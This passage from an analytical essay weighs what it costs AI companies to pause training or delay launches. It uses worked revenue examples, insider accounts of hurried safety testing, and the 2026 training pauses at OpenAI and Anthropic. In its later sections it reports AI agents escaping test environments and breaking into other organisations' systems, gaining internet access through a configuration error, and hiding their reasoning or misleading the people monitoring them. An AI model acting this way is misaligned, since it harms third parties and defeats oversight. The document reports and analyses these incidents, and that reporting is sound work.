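| No use moves to a fallback | $16 million | $66 million |
| The new model would add 30% to revenue | $49 million | $20 million |
| A rival launches first and takes $1.2 billion of business | $45 million | $20 million |

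Apart from any lasting damage, delaying a new model costs more per day than suspending a deployed one if the new model would add more revenue than the suspension would remove. In the example, the suspension removes 12% of revenue (30% of 40%) and the new model would add 10%, so the suspension costs more per day. The two would cost the same if 75% of use moved to the fallback.

The total cost of a pause depends as much on its length as on its daily cost. Training pauses tend to last for weeks, while a company might need only hours or days to repair or roll back a deployed model. The six-week delay would cost the invented company as much as suspending its main model for 35 days with the original fallback, or for ten days without a fallback.

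Growth can change the result much more. The $690 million estimate holds only if the delay affects one model and the next arrives on its original date. But developers use each model to build its successors, so delaying one may delay all the later ones. Suppose the company's revenue doubles every year and all of that growth comes from new models. If a six-week delay stops growth for six weeks, and growth then resumes at the same rate, the company takes in about $6.4 billion less over the year. That is roughly nine times the simpler estimate, and more than twice the cost of suspending the main model for six weeks with no fallback.

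This is an extreme case, because a company also grows by selling its existing models to more people and may catch up later. Still, it explains why a fast-growing developer could fear a training pause more than a short interruption, even though the interruption would anger more customers.

### Idle chips and staff

A training pause can look cheap because existing customers lose nothing, especially if the company finds other work for its chips and employees. The chips are the larger expense. Take-or-pay contracts require the company to pay rent even when the chips are idle, and the hardware loses value in the meantime. If a chip stays useful for four years, six idle weeks waste about 3% of its life.

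The company can try to use the chips for something else during the pause, such as serving customers. But the postponed training run will still need chips later, and those chips won't be available for other work. The net gain from reusing the chips is therefore what they earn during the pause minus what they would have earned later.

Suppose the chips set aside for the training run could serve customers who would pay $10 million a day. In six weeks they would earn $420 million. The result then depends on when the company is short of computing:

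- If it is short now but will have plenty of chips later, the pause frees them at a good time. The cost of the delay falls from $690 million to $270 million.
- If it is short both now and later, it gains $420 million now and loses the same amount when the training run takes the chips back. The delay still costs $690 million.
- If the chips sit idle now and the company is short later, it loses the later sales as well, and the delay costs $1.1 billion.

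A company that pauses a training run can also use its chips for work other than serving customers. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models in November and would use the time and computing for their later training instead. In that case the "pause" would be part of a normal cycle and cost very little. A third user, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. That makes outright deception less likely, but a company could honestly delay one training run while using its chips for other work it values nearly as much.

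During the delay, dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued, and that this would recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

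Whether the transfers reduce or increase the cost depends on how long they last. If Anthropic needed the safety work anyway, having the engineers do it during the delay avoids wasting their salaries. But if they stay in their new jobs after pretraining starts, the company will have fewer people improving its models in the following months. RogerDearnaley argued that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that moving researchers was another. A six-week pause can therefore set progress back by more than six weeks, though some of the security work may also prevent losses, such as theft of the model.

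### The ChatGPT sign-up freeze

Freed computing capacity would be most valuable to a company that was turning customers away, as OpenAI was in September 2026. On 10 September, a week after Astra's launch, it stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, and stopped existing customers from upgrading to Pro. OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, called demand for Astra "unprecedented" and said the company had restricted Pro because that plan strained its systems the most.

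OpenAI kept the freeze narrow. Existing Pro subscribers were unaffected, and new customers could still buy a $100 plan. The API also stayed open (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The $200 plan was due to reopen on 30 September with about half its former allowance, measured at API prices (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI had cut those prices, so each dollar of allowance covered more use. OpenAI has since added a $500 plan with the highest allowance (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*).

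The episode supports part of the argument that a training pause can pay for itself. OpenAI had customers ready to pay and too few chips to serve them, so it could have used spare capacity. But the customers it turned away would probably have brought in little revenue per chip, because a heavy user on a flat fee can use far more computing than an API customer who pays the same amount. OpenAI did not publish how many people it refused. If it was 100,000, and each subscribed a month late, the company lost $20 million in fees, a small sum for a business with a run-rate close to $50 billion. Some of them presumably bought the $100 plan in the meantime, reducing the loss, while others may have gone to a competitor and stayed there.

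A company short of chips will usually turn away its least profitable customers first. Pausing a training run frees chips to serve those customers, so the freed chips are worth the revenue those customers would bring in. Valuing the chips at the company's average revenue per chip would make the pause look much cheaper than it is.

OpenAI had also paused some internal training runs by the time the freeze began, but this did not free enough capacity to prevent it. Siddiqui reported the two events together but did not suggest that the paused runs had freed chips for customers. They may have freed too few, or OpenAI may have used the chips for safety tests or other training. Some chips may also have been unsuitable for customer use. Anthropic, for instance, now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of chips to make theft harder, and letting customer traffic into such a group could defeat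 that purpose.

OpenAI had also run short of computing capacity in November 2023, when it stopped new sign-ups for the $20 Plus plan after a surge in use. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, but it still ran short in 2026. When shortages keep returning, postponing a training run frees chips for paying customers now but is likely to take chips from them later, which cancels much of the benefit.

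A shortage of chips for serving users also lowers the cost of delay. According to Osmonbekov, Astra could use up subscribers' allowances faster than OpenAI's previous flagship. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its new model loses less revenue by delaying it. If the invented company had enough chips for only half of the extra demand, delaying its launch would cost $8 million a day rather than $16 million until more capacity arrived.

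The September freeze therefore shows that the computing freed by a pause can have some value, but it doesn't show that pausing development is cheap. For a company with growing revenue and close rivals, the lost progress could easily be worth more than anything it earns from the chips during the pause.

### Losses that customers can see

Losing a sale today feels very different to the people making the decision from losing one that might have happened next spring, even though a dollar total counts both as the same kind of loss. When a company suspends a model, the sales team can name the customers who have stopped paying. Those customers complain, publicly if they are angry enough, and competitors know which customers to approach. If the company delays a model it never announced, customers don't know they are missing anything.

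The gain from a new model is also uncertain. An expected increase of 10% might mean an even chance of 20% or nothing. Some models do disappoint, as GPT-6.2 did at its debut in late 2026. Delaying a model that would have sold poorly costs the company little, but it learns how well a model sells only after launching it.

Economists have long observed that drug regulators who worry about blame will tend to approve drugs too slowly. Everyone can see the patients harmed by a bad drug they approved, but hardly anyone can identify the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. The comparison only partly fits an AI company, because its employees and investors know that a delay may cost them money, and they press for a launch even when the public knows nothing about the delay.

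Outsiders mostly can't see what a delay costs, so a company can also exaggerate it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay saying that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come at a real competitive cost, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That is plausible, but outsiders don't know when the next model would otherwise have been ready or how much it would have earned. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about Anthropic, since nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. A company can therefore get credit for an expensive sacrifice when the pause cost it little, or not be believed when the pause cost it a lot.

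### Settling doubts before and after release

These differences give companies a commercial reason to look for safety problems before a launch. Suppose the new model may have a flaw that would take six weeks to repair. If the invented company finds it before the launch, the repair costs $690 million in delayed sales. If it finds the flaw after the model has become its main product, a six-week suspension costs about $830 million, plus perhaps $1.2 billion in churn. Finding the flaw early therefore saves about $1.3 billion. Two more weeks of testing would cost $230 million, which is worth spending if the tests have at least a 17% chance of finding such a flaw.

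The same calculation can give a company too little reason to test for rare disasters. If two weeks of testing had only a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the testing would pay for itself only if finding the flaw saved the company at least $23 billion. The company might skip the testing even if the flaw could do much more damage than that to other people. Commercial caution therefore protects better against fairly common faults that would drive customers away than against unlikely catastrophes.

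After the launch, the company has a financial reason to doubt bad news about its model. Suppose new evidence suggests a 10% chance that its main model will cause a serious incident during the six weeks needed to investigate and fix the model. The incident would cost $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business, so the expected loss from leaving the model running is $500 million. Suspending the model would cost $830 million, not counting customers who leave, so a company that considered only its own money would leave it running.

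If the incident would also cause $20 billion of damage to others, the total expected loss would be $2.5 billion, and suspending the model would probably be better for society, depending on how much users rely on it. The company could get this wrong without being reckless, because the evidence may be ambiguous, the loss of revenue is certain, and waiting another day for better data always sounds reasonable. Acting on the same doubt before release would have been easier because no customer would have lost anything.

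A company can reduce this temptation by restricting only the dangerous features, or by preparing a good fallback in advance. If 90% of use could move to an older model, a six-week suspension would cost about $280 million instead of $830 million, again before churn. That is less than the company's own expected loss of $500 million, so it would have a selfish reason to suspend the model. Keeping the older model ready takes chips and staff that could be used for something newer, and in most months the company will get little in return.

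## Insiders' accounts of hurried releases

The cost of a delay is a reason a company might hurry a launch, but it doesn't show that any company has. Employees who test models are among the few people who know whether this has happened, and some have talked to journalists, mostly anonymously. Some say that testing of a particular model was cut short to meet a launch date. Others say that AI research as a whole is moving too fast, which could be true even if every released model had been tested thoroughly.

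### Bard and Bing in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity alarmed Google, whose search business it seemed to threaten. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Competition affected the timing of both launches.

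In April 2023, Bloomberg reported on Bard's launch, citing 18 current and former Google employees and internal messages. Staff who tried Bard before its public release had called it a "pathological liar" and warned that its advice on scuba diving could get someone killed. According to Bloomberg's sources, reviewers judged that Bard wasn't ready, and Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

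Delaying Bard by a few more weeks would not have stopped it from inventing facts, since chatbots still do that years later. Google's only realistic choices were to launch a flawed product with warnings or stay out of the market for a long time. No serious injury from Bard's early answers is publicly known.

More testing would probably have helped Bing. Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations, and it declared its love for a New York Times columnist. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five questions, a simple fix it could have made before the launch if it had tested long conversations properly. It also had some warning, because users in India had complained of rude replies from an early version in late 2022.

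Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said he had been told that Microsoft ran those tests in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests. As far as anyone knows, the episode embarrassed Microsoft but did not seriously hurt anyone.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The best-documented case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported on it that July, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which were meant to detect catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically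 failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in one week.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, who took the company's side and spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", which was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI and its critics therefore agreed that the testing took a week and that the schedule was tight, but disagreed about whether the schedule harmed the work.

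The team had tried to make up for the short schedule. A few weeks before the launch, it rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

In April, the team had agreed on a fallback plan with executives including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution that also protected the launch date, because OpenAI could respond to a bad result by switching versions instead of delaying the release.

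It is unclear whether more time would have changed the decision. Many of the employees who objected to the rush expected GPT-4o to pass anyway. OpenAI has said that more than 70 external experts helped assess the model's risks, but that doesn't show how long they had or whether they could examine the final version. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" risk, the highest rating its rules then allowed for a released model.

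The Wall Street Journal reported the following month, however, that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. If so, another week or two of testing might have led OpenAI to fix the model before launch or use the fallback plan. Nobody has publicly linked a serious harm to the shortened tests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, but that update had gone through separate tests.

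The pressure to release GPT-4o seems to have come mainly from Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before the conference, and the Journal reported that executives wanted to get ahead of it. Lost sales were probably a smaller concern. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was reportedly about $3.4 billion at the time, so if GPT-4o was going to raise it by 10%, a week's delay would have cost about $6.5 million. The publicity lost by launching a week after Google might have been worth much more.

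### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch. He and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had led the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control future AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

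Leike knew firsthand what his team had received. But his complaint was about how OpenAI divided its money and computing power over many months, and he didn't claim that a deadline had cut short the tests of a particular model. More chips for superalignment would hardly have changed the GPT-4o decision. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he soon had a stake in a competitor. However, his criticism lost him goodwill at OpenAI, and he had nothing obvious to gain from inventing it.

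William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier products, which suggests that the rush in May wasn't an isolated case.

In June 2024, Saunders, Kokotajlo and other current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter calling for AI companies to be more open and to protect whistleblowers better, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AI that can do anything a person can. The company replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The letter supports the view that some staff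 distrusted the company, but it adds little evidence about any one launch.

### From months to days

Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some of those testing o3, which was due out within days, had less than a week. The sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

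The report contained one strong piece of evidence that testing time matters. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A team with one week would presumably have missed them. But the GPT-4 testers were also working out how to test such a model, and later teams could reuse what they learned.

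The sources also criticised how OpenAI used the time it had, as described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*:

- OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised material, such as biology data, to see how dangerous they could become. This takes custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.
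- OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, unfinished versions of a model that it continued to train afterwards. A former technical employee called this bad practice, because the version that customers receive may behave differently.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation works well for tests with fixed questions, which a computer can run overnight. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which people tend to find by using a model for a long time.

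The comparison of six months with a few days also exaggerates the change somewhat. OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's six months correcting the model's behaviour and preparing it for sale, not just testing its safety. And o3 was an improved version of a model OpenAI had already released, while GPT-4 was a bigger and less predictable change from earlier models. A fairer comparison would count the hours testers spent on the final version of each model, but no such figures are public.

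It is unknown whether more testing time would have kept o3 off the market. OpenAI released it on 16 April, and no catastrophe followed. Two months later, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's executives said they expected some of o3's successors to reach the "high" risk level for biological weapons and that the company was increasing its safety testing. This implies that OpenAI did not think o3 had reached that level, but also that the margin was shrinking while testers were complaining about a lack of time.

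### What companies and outside testers disclose

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, describe tests and results at length but rarely mention how many days the testers had or whether anyone asked for more time. Those details could settle some of these disputes.

METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model. Rushed tests of dangerous capabilities therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

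OpenAI allowed more time to test gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, which anyone could download and modify. Its staff fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI has described a "multi-week process" in which outside assessors reviewed its methods and results, though they didn't repeat the expensive tests. The extra care makes sense because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It also shows that OpenAI chose to run the short tests reported in April and could allow more time when it thought the stakes were high enough.

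### The pace of research in 2026

In 2026, many more insiders spoke publicly, but they talked less about launch dates. July's open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), asked for tools to control the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems build better ones. Such development could speed up even inside a company that releases nothing. An AFP report carried as ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) misdescribed the letter as a call to slow down the release of the most advanced models.

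The letter is better evidence of competition than of hurried testing. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for misbehaving models, worried that safety work might not keep up with development and that competition between countries would leave very little room for error. Neither accused OpenAI of rushing a specific model.

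The signers also took less personal risk than those of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter publicly, and senior executives at both companies signed it. Employees could sign without criticising their bosses, which helps explain the large number of signatures. For the same reason, the number doesn't show how many employees thought their own company was being careless.

Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

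Yet Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried about what would happen as competition intensified, and made an informed prediction in his interview with Mills: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview summarised in Greek by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

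Coxon's testimony is more credible because leaving cost him money. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He also had nothing to gain from making Anthropic look powerful or reckless. But he worked on pretraining, so he may have known little about how the company tested finished models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. A few more weeks before a launch would not solve that problem. Hubinger's statement is therefore an argument about how fast to build more capable models, and is little evidence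 of whether Anthropic tested its existing ones properly.

### Staff concerns about unreleased models

Late in 2026, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about their companies' unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The sources said that some of the models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that in some tests, staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control.

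Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several feared executives would put profit ahead of safety in release decisions, and felt their leaders had become "out of touch" with the risks.

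OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Delaying a launch does not protect the company's own staff and systems, which are the first exposed if a model deceives its monitors.

These employees feared that executives would choose profit, but they were predicting decisions the companies had not yet made. Axios did not report a case in which an executive had overruled safety staff to release such a model, and by then both companies had delayed launches or training over safety concerns, so the prediction isn't certain to come true. Still, the employees had seen test results that outsiders hadn't, and they gave their warning before the launch decision, when it could still affect it. The complaints about GPT-4o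 became public two months after its launch, too late to influence the decision to release it.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company in protest are not typical of its staff. An employee who thinks a week of testing is plenty has no reason to resign or call a newspaper. Testers also know how little time they had, but not always what executives knew when they set the release date. But employees who stay usually own shares that gain value from a successful launch, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

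Contracts have kept others quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it. Kokotajlo said that several current employees who supported the June 2024 letter still did so anonymously because they feared retaliation. Confidentiality agreements remain common and can stop former employees from giving details outsiders would need to check a claim, such as the date testing began.

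News coverage can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* are two of the many articles based on the Financial Times' eight sources, so together they count as one piece of evidence. Since newspapers don't report that a model received enough testing and launched without trouble, nobody can tell from these accounts what share of launches are hurried.

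Most of the detailed accounts concern OpenAI. This may be because it hurried more, or because it has more former employees willing to talk and more reporters covering it. A company with no whistleblowers can still be less careful than OpenAI. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card didn't mention any safety testing before release, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results, but no insider has said whether it did.

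## Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. These pauses show what executives did when caution had a commercial cost, whereas the employees who spoke to Axios could only predict what executives would do. Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies' own statements.

### OpenAI's August pause

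In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of the training of GPT-6 Astra, which it was preparing to launch. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

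OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, gives a fuller account. During the two weeks, staff isolated the training systems more thoroughly, expanded monitoring and raised the standard of behaviour that models had to meet. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI held back some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set tougher requirements for the systems they would run on. The main large run affected by this hold restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

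OpenAI acknowledged in a post that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say by how much. Astra launched two days later, so its delay can't have continued much past the post. The longer hold affected Astra's successors, and any sales lost because of it would have come months later.

The pause was only partly voluntary. OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards even during development, so continuing as before could have broken OpenAI's own rules. The company could have amended the rules, but it would have had to do so weeks after a widely reported security failure.

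OpenAI reported that the new model, Astra, behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when running without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the pause, because OpenAI credited several long-running projects, some of which changed the model as early as pretraining.

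### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. At a staff meeting earlier that month, according to Siddiqui, Altman had discussed asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause, but OpenAI paused alone.

This pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped much of its internal use of them. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

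While training was paused, OpenAI tested its defences by having its strongest models try to escape from the training systems, according to its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October. The models found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network before it resumed training.

OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on these attacks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, so not all of the chips were idle. This reduced the waste, but the same chips would otherwise have been improving a model that OpenAI could sell.

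Since the pause ended, OpenAI has continued to train its frontier models without access to the live internet, and has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them to practise on. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would look like. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. If models trained on stored pages turn out to be worse at using real websites, the restriction could do OpenAI more harm than the 11-day pause did.

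Altman and Brockman discussed the pause again on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that it had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They gave it as an example of a safety decision the company had made without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They did not say whether the cost was lost sales, a later launch or a smaller lead. They were also arguing for shared standards, and their argument is stronger if the pause put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

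Brockman has said more specifically that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects, which suggests that the safety work took people away from products as well as research. But those projects could account for much less than a quarter of the staff or expected revenue, since a company will presumably pause its least urgent work first.

The pause may have cost OpenAI roughly $150 million in sales, or 0.3% of a year's revenue. This estimate assumes that the pause delayed the next model's launch by the full 11 days and that the model was going to raise run-rate revenue, then close to $50 billion, by 10%, as in the earlier example of the invented company. The true cost could be several times larger if the delay carried over to every later model, or close to nothing if engineers made up the time.

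### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises tasks. The pause followed a series of incidents in which AI models, including Anthropic's, took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. It was narrower than OpenAI's pauses because training in lower-risk environments could continue.

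Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while avoiding a slowdown big enough to send customers to a more capable rival. Pausing only the riskiest training environments suits companies trying to look careful without falling behind. It stops the training most likely to cause another incident, and the model can keep improving at everything else.

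### From November to January

Anthropic's second pause was the longest of the year and had not ended by early December. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, he said the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

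Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think they were exaggerated. They are unlikely to explain the delay, because Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned it in October.

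The word "release" in the headline of Nolan's article is misleading because the company postponed the start of training, which comes many stages before a launch. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers Anthropic's separate decision to hold back the general release of some newer models.

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Before adopting major new training methods, the company is also checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

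The staff transfers may cost more than the delay because, according to Nolan, the employees who have already moved to safety and security will stay there indefinitely. They came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and more employees, including several senior leaders, are now following them.

### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

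An estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, strengthens his case. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report published by the television station WPXI. At that pace, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as 12 weeks in 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the equivalent could be anywhere from about eight to 18 weeks.

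But Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the six weeks and could keep improving its existing models. METR thought most of the speed-up came from the company's own use of AI, which also continued. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the delay. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two or three days later, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was a slight underestimate. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, so he may be inclined to see Anthropic's step as too small.

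The two figures measure different things, so both could be roughly right. One model may launch six weeks late while the company's overall progress hardly slows, because researchers find other improvements in the meantime. The financial cost depends heavily on which figure is closer to the delay that customers experience. If a new model adds 10% to Anthropic's October run-rate of $81 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $930 million in revenue, and a delay of two or three days would cost between $44 million and $67 million.

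### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's 14-day rule, which Amodei described as an experiment, requires the company to wait before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work.

The rule slows Anthropic's research because its engineers must keep using the previous model for two weeks, losing only the new model's advantage over the old one. If Anthropic finished three such models a year, its researchers would spend about six weeks of the year without the best tool available. The rule doesn't stop the company from selling the new model, and two weeks of safety tests would probably come before a launch anyway.

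Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the six-week pretraining delay. Its effect is larger because it applies to one model after another, and each model would otherwise have helped to build the next. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, his median forecast is that it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

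Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, for which Lifland's forecasts are about two months and three and a half to five months. All these numbers are very uncertain. Anthropic has also promised only to try the rule, and could drop it just when a new model became most useful for research.

### Checking a pause from outside

*Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the pretraining delay on trust. Outsiders can't check the original date or the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, the company kept launching products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and the updated Fable and Mythos models in November.

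The 14-day rule has a similar weakness. Much safety research also makes a model more useful, so how much the rule restricts depends on what counts as safety work, which Anthropic decides. Amodei did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model. The post quotes his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which also applies to his own experiment.

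The weakest objection to the claim that Anthropic delayed training is that it launched models in the autumn. A training pause, by definition, leaves existing models on sale, and the models launched that autumn had finished pretraining before the next pretraining run was due to begin. The launches are not evidence against the delay, though they do show that it cost the company little in the short term.

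Anthropic also has a fairly good answer to the suspicion that it invented the delay. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, which is why even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company moved something. The staff transfers would also make a fake delay harder to hide.

Anthropic's best reply is to give outsiders access. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with the outside "embedded evaluators" it promised in September. According to thezvi, they don't yet have full access. If they did, they could look up the date in earlier planning documents and check the computing records to see whether a large training run had started.

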